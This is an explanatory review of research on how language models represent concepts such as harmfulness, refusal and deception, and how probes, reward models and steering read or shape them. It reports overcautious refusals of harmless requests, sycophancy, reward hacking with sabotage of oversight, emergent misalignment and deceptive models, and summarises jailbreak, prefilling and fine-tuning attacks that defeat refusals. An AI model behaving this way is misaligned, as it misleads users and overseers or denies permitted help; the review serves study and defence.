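# Explicit and Emergent Representation of Safety-Relevant Concepts in Trained Models

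## What it means to supervise a concept or to let it emerge

Developers of AI systems often want a model's behaviour to depend on one property, such as whether a request is harmful, an answer is false, or a conversation is a test. Researchers call such a property a *concept*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, uses the word more broadly for any reusable unit of information, including units that people have no name for. Safety work mostly needs concepts that can be named, because developers have to be able to specify them.

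A developer can get a model to act on a concept in two broad ways. In *explicit supervision*, the developer labels examples of the concept and trains the model's internal state, or an output reserved for the concept, to match the labels. Alternatively, the developer can reward good behaviour without labelling the concept. If telling harmful requests from harmless ones helps the model earn the reward, training will tend to produce some internal encoding of the difference, called an *emergent representation*. Labels give the developer something to inspect and correct, but they may be crude, and a model can match them on the training examples for the wrong reasons. An emergent representation suits the model's task, but no one has specified what it represents.

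One example is an assistant that must decide whether a request is harmful. The model turns the input request *x* into internal numbers *h*, and from those it produces an output *y*, which is either an answer or a refusal. The label *c* is 1 if a person would label the request harmful and 0 if they would label it harmless.

### Activations, losses and the tools for reading them

A language model splits a request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network computes new lists from the old ones, using many adjustable numbers called weights. The final layer gives a probability for each possible next token. The lists in between are the model's *activations*. For the assistant, *h* can be the list for the last token of the request at one middle layer.

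To train a model's weights, the developer chooses a *loss*, a number that is high when the output is bad, for instance when the model gave a low probability to the actual next word. *Gradient descent* computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over many examples. The procedure does not refer to harm, but if encoding harmfulness in *h* lowers the loss, these steps will tend to build such an encoding, in whatever form they happen to reach.

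It would be convenient if a single number in *h* stood for harm. Usually none does, because individual units in these networks respond to several unrelated concepts. Many concepts do correspond roughly to a *direction*, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list. The usual recipe for finding one is a subtraction:

*v* = (average *h* over harmful requests) − (average *h* over harmless requests), rescaled to length one.

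In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed their harmfulness direction this way from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The product *v* · *h* then measures how strongly a new request expresses the concept. Adding a multiple of *v* to *h* while the model runs, which researchers call steering, can change the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation. Some concepts take curved or more complicated forms, and a direction that controls a behaviour may be only one of several structures behind it.

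A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations without changing the model. The simplest kind estimates the probability that a request is harmful as σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where *h* is the activation vector and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher fits *w* and *b* to labelled requests.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained without labels, that approximates *h* as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Its loss is the squared error between *h* and the reconstruction, plus a penalty on the total size of the feature values that keeps most of them at zero. A person then looks at which texts activate a feature and names it. They might name a feature "harmful request" because it responds to requests for poison, when "chemistry with warnings" would fit it better.

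### Where the name enters

Explicit supervision and emergent representation are opposite ends of a scale, and a developer can introduce the word "harmful" at several points along it.

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give the preferred kind more often. A rater who marks down burglary instructions may well have "harmful" in mind, and the rating guidelines may define the word at length, but the model receives only a score for *y*, not the label. Any representation that forms in *h* does so because it helps to earn that score.

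The developer can also name the model's encoding of a concept after training. To do this, they collect *h* for a set of requests with known *c* and fit a probe or a direction, leaving the weights unchanged. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues built a harmfulness detector called SIREN this way, using probes to find relevant neurons in many layers and combining those neurons' activations. The labels supervise only the detector, so the model's own encoding remains emergent and its name is a hypothesis.

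With an extra loss, the labels change the model itself:

total loss = loss on *y* + λ × loss on predicting *c* from *h*.

λ sets how much the second term counts. At zero, only the main task shapes how the model encodes harm. Above zero, gradient descent also adjusts the weights to make *c* easy to read from *h*, even if the main task doesn't require it. Methods can also combine emergence and supervision. Chua and colleagues first find directions for harmfulness and refusal in an existing model, then fine-tune it with a loss that penalises the model when a harmful request doesn't activate both.

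The most explicit form of supervision builds the named concept into the architecture. In a concept bottleneck, the model computes a harmfulness score *ĉ* from *h* and then computes *y* from *ĉ* alone, so changing the score from 1 to 0 by hand should turn a refusal into an answer.

Treating all this as one scale has some mathematical support. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares bottlenecks with sparse autoencoders in image models and argues that the two differ in how they choose their directions, "not in kind". Both describe activations through a set of directions with nonnegative coefficients. A typical bottleneck fits the coefficients to human labels, while an autoencoder fits them to reconstruct *h*. The shared geometry does not make the results equally trustworthy. Many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations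 about equally well, and a small change in an autoencoder's settings can yield a quite different set of features, so Rocchi and colleagues use the labelled concepts as a partial check on the unlabelled ones.

The words "implicit" and "explicit" have an older use in machine ethics. In 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished implicit from explicit ethical agents, and he restated the distinction in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, as a cash machine does when it pays out the right amount. An explicit one can identify and process ethical information across varied situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor classified agents by what they can do, whereas the question for a developer of the assistant is how an encoding arose and who fixed its meaning. A system can therefore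 be explicit in one sense and not the other. A network that had worked out a rich notion of harm without labels could count as explicit for Moor, who allowed that a neural net might acquire ethical insight through training. A hand-labelled "harmful" switch wired to a stock refusal is closer to his implicit agent. Moor also thought the difference between implicit and explicit agents might sometimes be only a matter of degree.

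### Three tests

Wherever the name enters, the same questions apply to the unit that carries it, whether that unit is a direction, a feature or a bottleneck score:

1. Does the unit mean what its label says?
2. Does the model's behaviour depend on it?
3. Do both of these hold under distribution shift (data unlike the training data), under attack, and after further training?

Philosophers have asked for something similar before saying that a network represents a property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria from Harding, who requires that the system use the information for its task and that the activations could, in principle, misrepresent the property. The paper drops the second requirement, but it is worth keeping for safety engineers because it lets them describe a high harmfulness signal on a harmless request as an error.

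A probe's high accuracy is weak evidence that its label fits, because a flexible enough probe can pick up accidental patterns. Researchers therefore often train the same probe on random labels and report the gap between the two accuracies. A harder problem arises when a related concept nearly always occurs with the intended one. Models that refuse harmful requests have a direction for refusal, which people often mistook for a direction for harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) distinguished the two by examining requests that the model had handled wrongly, such as harmful ones it accepted. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations group by whether the request is harmful. At the end of the prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, they group by whether the model will refuse, so a harmful request that it will accept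 is grouped with the harmless ones.

To check this, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and had the model reply "No" or "Certainly". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The first result is more persuasive, because a direction that merely triggered refusals should have pushed the model toward "No". The second is less informative, because "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request and also sounds like a refusal.

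**Dependence.** A concept can be perfectly readable from *h* and still not be used to produce *y*. Suppose *h* has only two numbers. The number *a* is 1 when the request is harmful, and *b* is 1 when it contains an alarming word. The probe reads *a*, but the rest of the assistant uses only *b* and refuses whenever *b* is 1.

| Request | *a* | *b* | Probe's reading | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
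| How do I build a bomb? | 1 | 1 | harmful | refuses |
| How do I bake bread? | 0 | 0 | harmless | answers |
| How do I kill a frozen program? | 0 | 1 | harmless | refuses |
| How do I get into my neighbour's bank account? | 1 | 0 | harmful | answers |

The probe is right every time, but setting *a* to zero in every row would not change the last column. If the developer had tested only requests like the first two, the assistant would have seemed to refuse because of harm.

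A model can carry information that it does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from word representations learned in earlier training. When the models started with random word representations instead, accuracy for that design fell to about 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Similarly, an assistant may already represent information about crime before it is trained to refuse, because its earlier training included a great deal of text on the subject.

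The direct way to test whether a model depends on a concept is to remove the concept and see how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT, an early language model. They trained a linear probe, deleted the part of *h* along the probe's direction, and repeated the process until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Deleting fine-grained parts of speech cut the model's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56%, so losing directions of any kind explains only part of the drop. A probe could find the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information changed word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the later layers did not need the information, because, as Barez and colleagues point out,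 a model may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another route.

Safety-relevant concepts show the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in a version of Google's Gemma 2 that they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features most closely aligned with the probe and those that most affected the model's answer. Twelve features appeared in the top hundred of both lists. Deleting shared features flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on the number deleted, compared with 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. The contrast was much smaller on held-out data, 12% against 8.5%, so the exact ratio is not very reliable. The deletions mostly shifted answers from "true" to "false" rather than making the model honest.

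A probe's score can evidently be statistically significant while still well below the level at which its direction becomes useful for control. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a direction in a small model that predicted capitulation better than chance, with a probe score of 0.632, but deleting it had no effect on behaviour. Deleting a direction that scored 0.710 in a second model also had no effect, while deleting one that scored 0.778 in a third reduced capitulation by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish what score is high enough.

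The output must depend on *a* if someone wants to change the assistant's behaviour through it, but not if they only want to use it as an alarm. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A simple direction, built from a question about doing something dangerous with the answers "yes" and "no", separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly. It worked as a detector even though no one had shown that the model used it.

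A unit that does well on meaning and dependence in the laboratory can still lack **persistence** and fail later. Harmfulness probes in *False Sense of Security* (2025) were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from elsewhere. Drops that large suggest that the probes had learned superficial patterns from the start, and that the label "harmful" never quite described what they detected.

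Attackers can target the link between a concept and behaviour as well as the concept itself. Chua and colleagues examined three kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Rewording the request suppressed the harmfulness signal, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. In the persona and rewording jailbreaks, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its harmful response, too late to stop it. A developer who checked the assistant's *h* only at the end of the request would miss their return.

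Further training can also make the tests give different results. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness signal persisted after fine-tuning that taught a model to accept harmful instructions. A probe on such a model would still classify the bank account request correctly, even as the assistant continued to answer it.

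## Training from human preferences, with no named concept

Developers usually teach an assistant to refuse requests like the one about the bank account by showing people pairs of answers and asking which they prefer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns those choices into a training signal. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe RLHF as the dominant way to align language models with human values.

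### From comparisons to a trained model

The comparisons first go into training a *reward model*. This is usually a language model whose output layer the developer has replaced with one that gives a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), as the score of answer *y* to request *x*. For two answers *a* and *b* to the same request, the scores imply a probability that a rater will prefer *a*:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)).

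Here σ is the same function that turns a probe's output into a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice.

Suppose that *a* declines the bank account request, *b* gives the requested instructions, and the rater prefers *a*. An untrained reward model might score them 0.2 and 0.7. It then gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(−0.5), or about 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. Gradient descent raises *r*(*a*) and lowers *r*(*b*), and the gradient for each score has magnitude 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. After many comparisons, the scores might be 1.5 and −0.5. The probability is now 0.88, the loss is 0.13, and the gradient's magnitude has fallen to 0.12.

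The developer then trains the assistant to maximise

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(assistant ‖ reference model).

The KL divergence measures how far the assistant's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, normally the assistant as it was before this stage. A larger β reduces the penalty for this movement, so reward has more influence on training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the optimal solution, which real training only approximates. This solution multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

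Suppose the assistant used to refuse the bank account request 30% of the time, and *a* and *b* are its only possible answers. With β = 1, refusal gets a weight of 0.3 × *e*^1.5 = 1.34 and the instructions get 0.7 × *e*^−0.5 = 0.42, so the assistant now refuses 76% of the time. Its expected reward rises from 0.10 to 1.02, and subtracting the penalty of 0.45 leaves 0.57. Refusing every time would give a reward of 1.5 but a penalty of 1.20, leaving only 0.30. With β = 2, the penalty counts half as much, and the assistant refuses 96% of the time.

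These formulas have no term for harmfulness or honesty. The rater may have rejected *b* because it would help a thief, was rude, or was too long, but the reward model is trained only on the rater's preference for *a*.

### The case for leaving concepts unnamed

A developer who wanted to name every relevant concept would have to foresee all the ways an answer can be bad, including condescension, padding and false confidence. People can reject a condescending answer without being able to define condescension. When they compare answers, they also settle trade-offs that a list of concepts would leave open, such as how much rudeness to tolerate in a correct answer.

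Zhang, Shi and colleagues point out that comparisons also cost much less than rating answers separately on several qualities, and give annotators less to disagree about. They trained their own reward model on a public set of about 80,000 comparisons.

A theoretical argument also supports collecting more data. Shapira and colleagues show that if raters' preferences fit the σ formula, a flexible enough reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns scores that reproduce those preferences exactly. The scores then reflect everything the raters care about, including things the developer would never have listed and some the developer would have wanted to exclude.

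### What the training leaves inside a model

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues tested whether models had learned the preferences behind their feedback, using a case where the right answer was known. They rewarded small models for writing positive film reviews, scored with a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. They then ran sparse autoencoders on the five layers that training had changed most, and trained a probe to estimate the reward implied by the activations. If the list rates "precious" as positive but the probe's estimate for it is negative, the model has learned something other than the feedback. The features associated with positive estimates were similar to those GPT-4 identified as relevant to the task. However, the probe was trained on distances between activations for matched good and bad examples,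 so it cannot show that the model's output depends on the difference in activations.

When training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, much of the change is at the very start of its answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. Qi and colleagues also compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions token by token on harmful answers, and found that most of the difference was in the first few tokens. They call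 this *shallow safety alignment*.

The RLHF objective encourages changes concentrated in the opening words. If all refusals earn one reward and all sets of harmful instructions earn another, the best solution multiplies the probability of every refusal by one factor and of every set of instructions by another. When the opening words determine which kind of answer follows, training changes only the probabilities of those words, and an assistant that has started giving instructions would continue exactly as it did before training. Qi and colleagues add a practical reason. RLHF scores answers that the assistant generates itself, and an assistant that has learned to open with a refusal rarely generates a harmful opening, so RLHF rarely penalises what follows one.

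Attackers exploit this with prefilling attacks, in which they supply the start of the assistant's answer. Qi and colleagues found that prefilling a few harmful tokens raised the rate of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%. Attackers can also fine-tune the model, and six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. Training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals helps, but *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that a Gemma 2 model trained this way refused only 47% to 61% of the time after 500 harmful tokens.

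Li and Kim (2024) offer a more general account in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. A model that can carry out a harmful request must already have the knowledge to do it, so they argue that safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing, and to give it a few stock refusals. The paper's 2026 version calls this choice an "implicit binary classification task".

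Li and Kim compared a model's activations for a harmful request alone, for the request followed by the start of a refusal, and for the request followed by the start of a harmful answer. In Llama models with safety training, the bare request lay closer to the version with the refusal. Models without safety training showed no comparable preference for refusing. Li and Kim call this evidence necessary but not sufficient. In a pruning experiment, they removed 1.4% of the units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which raised the average success rate of attacks from 15.5% to 86.5% but lowered average accuracy on ordinary tasks only from 61.2% to 57.6%. This result fits a simple choice between refusing and answering, but it would also fit a model with a rich notion of harm that affects behaviour through a small refusal mechanism. This ambiguity is one reason some later work trains an explicit safety signal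 instead.

*Any-Depth Alignment* supports the second reading. In many of the models that Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested, starting the answer with 25 tokens of harmful text cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%. But when they interrupted the harmful answer with the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, most well-aligned models stopped and refused. A linear probe on the activations at those inserted tokens distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, and it still detected nearly all harmful answers at 2,500 tokens. Probes on the last ordinary token of the answer did much worse. In one DeepSeek model, the inserted tokens were less effective at restoring refusals even though the probe still worked almost perfectly, so the model had the information but mostly failed to act on it. However, the inserted tokens give the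 model a fresh chance to assess the text, and it may form its judgement at that point rather than hold it throughout the answer.

### Words that stand in for harm

An assistant that has learned to choose between fulfilling and refusing requests can still choose for the wrong reasons. In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a surface feature that happened to go with the right answer in training. The assistant that refuses to kill a frozen program is relying on the word "kill" in this way.

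Harmful requests contain plenty of harmless wording, and a model trained to refuse them can learn to refuse harmless requests with similar wording. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to keep only their harmless content. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 without safety training to refuse the original harmful requests. Its refusal rate on the harmless rewrites rose from 3.6% to 100%, and it also refused 96% of much looser paraphrases.

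The standard remedy is to mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 generic examples with just 248 that they had built from the rewrites:

| Training | School maths problems refused | Harmless but alarming requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Refusals and generic examples | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
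| Refusals and matched examples | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

A developer who tested the model in the second row only on harmful requests would think it nearly perfect. The model trained on the matched examples does far better on maths but is somewhat less safe, and it still refuses most harmless requests that look alarming. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so the figures are approximate.

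Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, watched shortcuts form while they trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In the first 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the models came to depend on the template, meaning the formatting around the user's message. Between steps 40 and 100 they depended on it less, but they refused more and more harmless requests, apparently because of sensitive words. By then the reward was close to its maximum, which left little to learn from, because the algorithm compares several answers to the same request and none counts as better if they all get the maximum reward. Reward models trained on comparisons have a similar weakness. In the bank account example, the push on the scores fell from 0.62 to 0.12 once the reward model could predict the rater's choice, and it would have fallen just as far if the prediction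 had been based on the word "bank".

To reduce excessive refusals, Liu and colleagues wrote harmless requests around the words that most affected refusals and trained the models to answer them. They also trained the models so that refusals depended less on the template. Together, these steps cut excessive refusals by more than 58%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits refusals into the statement of refusal and the explanation that follows, and finds that the statement contributes substantially to false refusals.

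### Emergent misalignment

Training can also produce a concept far broader than the examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which an assistant answers Python coding requests with insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

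According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear in controls where the training code was secure, or where it was insecure but the user had asked for it for educational purposes. This suggests that insecure code alone did not cause the effect, and that what the model learned depended on what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

These models learned by imitation, but Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers about code, health, law and car maintenance. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it before fine-tuning.

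The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. Under 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 25% were when the prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. They trained another version on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip. Even the educational control gave misaligned answers when the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

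Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Both ends of that range are uncertain because the most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, had also become less capable, and the fine-tuning method may not have reached enough of the least affected one, Qwen3.8-27B. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models' average misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions was 0.00, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18.

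Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and found a feature they named "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment. That repair may be incomplete, because Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment on code-like prompts after 10,000 examples of good behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment, but most of the rapid recovery disappeared when they controlled for the length of the answers.

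Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt's activations lay from the average for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, though this somewhat overstates the relationship because it uses the best layer for each combination and averages over groups of prompts. Their intervention is better evidence against a universal "misalignment direction". When they took such a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

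Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a weaker version of the same pattern, with activations from before fine-tuning predicting 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between prompts. Both explanations could be partly right if something like a persona feature becomes active mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. In either case, the training examples did not determine which concept the model would use to fit them or how widely it would apply that concept.

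### Sycophancy and reward hacking

An assistant can also give raters exactly what they prefer and still let the developer down. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false, and it often gets worse after preference training. Shapira and colleagues derive the size of the change for an assistant that follows the RLHF objective perfectly:

change in agreement rate = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*.

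Here *p* is how often the assistant agreed with the false belief before training, *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of *e*^(β*r*) over agreeing and correcting answers, and *Z* is its average over all answers. If the assistant agreed 30% of the time before training, and agreeing answers score 0.5 higher than corrections, the rate rises to 41% at β = 1 and to 76% at β = 4. An assistant that almost never agreed initially would barely change at moderate β, because *p*(1 − *p*) would be close to zero. The exponential also gives great weight to rare answers with very high scores, so strong optimisation can increase agreement even when corrections score better on average.

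Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the assistant more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

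The bias toward agreement comes from the comparisons. Raters may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. More data from the same raters would only make the reward model reproduce their bias more accurately. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The penalty requires a detector for agreement, which brings a named concept back into training. Shapira and colleagues warn that an assistant could learn to exploit the detector's errors. Other researchers have used lie detectors in labelling preferences.

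*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a training signal without doing what it was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks did not make models broadly misaligned, but did lead to more deception and more sabotage of oversight. Domingues and colleagues note that other groups did get emergent misalignment from reward hacking in 2025. One of those groups, MacDiarmid and colleagues, then applied RLHF to the affected model, but according to Dubiński and colleagues it stayed misaligned in some contexts.

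### Reward models with named attributes

A partial remedy is to put the names into the reward model. In the attribute-based designs that Zhang, Shi and colleagues review, annotators rate each answer on qualities such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity. A layer on top of an existing reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the final reward is their weighted sum:

*r* = *w*₁ × helpfulness + *w*₂ × safety + *w*₃ × verbosity.

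A developer can then see that an answer scored highest because it was long, and reduce *w*₃. But the ratings cost money, and a score labelled "safety" is still the output of a network, which may have learned to base it on alarming words.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues avoid the extra ratings by running a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model and computing the reward as a weighted sum of its features. The model trains on ordinary comparisons, and GPT-4o then gives the features names, such as "profanity" and "bypass restriction", based on the texts that activate them. Changing the weights on some safety-related features shifted the rewards on the targeted data as intended, with little effect elsewhere. But a reward computed from so many features is harder to check than one with three terms.

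Both designs name concepts only in the model that gives the scores. The assistant still receives one number for each answer, and it can get a high "safety" score by using a stock opening or avoiding a list of forbidden words.

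## Finding and steering concepts after training

After training an assistant on preferences, a developer can look for the directions that represent the concepts it formed and use them to monitor or steer it, even though the developer did not choose those concepts. Zou and colleagues named this approach *representation engineering* in 2023. Their work treated properties such as honesty and emotion as directions that a researcher can read and change, according to *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026).

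### From contrasting examples to a direction

To find a direction, a researcher needs examples that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for deception in Google's Gemma 2 9B, using a method Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had introduced the year before. They paired each factual statement with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. They supplied the statement as the model's answer and ignored its last five tokens. The activations they used therefore came from words like "The blue whale is the", before the sentence had become true or false. Since the words were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the instruction.

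Several methods can turn such activations into a direction, and they can give different results. Suppose an assistant's activation vector has only two numbers. For two deceptive answers it is (4, 6) and (6, 2), and for two honest answers it is (0, 3) and (2, −1). The averages are (5, 4) and (1, 1), so the difference of means is (4, 3). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction *v* = (0.8, 0.6). The deceptive answers score 6.8 and 6.0 along *v*, and the honest ones score 1.8 and 1.0. A monitor could raise an alarm when an answer scores above 3.9, halfway between the two groups' average scores.

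A logistic probe, unlike the difference of means, accounts for how activations vary within each group. Here, in both groups, the second number falls by 4 when the first rises by 2. If the researcher barely penalises large weights, training gives the probe a direction near (0.89, 0.45), which cancels out that variation. Both deceptive answers now score 6.3 and both honest ones score 1.3.

The two methods agree on all four examples but not on a new answer at (1, 6). Its score along the difference of means is 4.4, above the threshold. Its score along the probe's direction is 3.6, just under the halfway point of 3.8. Four examples are too few to determine whether the new answer is deceptive. A real activation vector has thousands of numbers, so the two methods can disagree in far more ways.

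### Adding a direction and removing it

As a formula, steering is

*h′* = *h* + α*v*.

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. With α = −5, the deceptive answer at (6, 2) moves to (2, −1), where one of the honest answers was. Researchers normally add the same vector at every token, in anywhere from a few layers to nearly all of them.

The researcher can also project the direction out, which removes whatever amount of it is present:

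*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

This formula needs *v* to have length one. For the deceptive answer at (6, 2), *h* · *v* is 6, so the formula subtracts (4.8, 3.6) and leaves (1.2, −1.6). The honest answer at (2, −1) has a score of 1 and also ends up at (1.2, −1.6), so later layers can no longer distinguish the two answers. The projection does not make the deceptive answer honest, because it moves both answers to a state that neither group was in before: they now score 0 along *v*, while the honest examples originally scored 1.0 and 1.8.

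If the researcher projects out the logistic probe's direction instead, the groups' averages still differ, at (−0.6, 1.2) for the deceptive answers and (−0.2, 0.4) for the honest ones. Projecting out the direction that separates the examples most cleanly does not always remove the most information about them.

### Choosing a better direction

Steering real models involves more choices, and some that look trivial have large effects. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B toward 512 concepts: fears, moods, personas, kinds of expert, and people who love a particular place. Half of their prompts began with an instruction that evoked the concept, such as an instruction to personify someone afraid of marriage. They took activations from one of the formatting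 tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, and varied only which one. The table gives the share of concepts they steered successfully.

| Concepts | Token that opens the assistant's header | Token that closes it | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| All five kinds | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

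A researcher who used only the closing token would have concluded that the model had no usable direction for most fears. A failed attempt to steer a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model has no direction for it.

Attention is the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones. Davarmanesh and colleagues' remedy, shown in the last column, was to choose at each layer the token that attended most to the instruction evoking the concept. Because the instruction affects some prompts much more than others, they also replaced the labels 1 and 0 with how strongly each token attended to it. Finally, they steered only the layers where this attention was consistently high. With all three changes, they steered about 95% of the concepts, compared with less than 50% for earlier methods. A concept counted as steered if the response expressed it, which is easier to achieve and to check for a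 gloomy mood than for honesty.

Much of the recent work concerns *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits that can be used for both reading and steering. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) scored a trait by averaging a model's layer-20 activations over its response and taking the dot product with the persona vector. It steered the model by adding the same vector with a positive or negative coefficient. In economic games, it recorded this score, another model's rating of how strongly the response expressed the trait, and what the tested model decided, such as how many dollars to share. The last measure matters because a steered model could sound more generous without giving away more money.

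*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors remained informative across pretraining checkpoints and later stages of training. The measured strength of a vector still depended on the layer, the coefficient and the sampling settings. A language model judged the responses, and it may be biased toward certain ways of expressing a trait.

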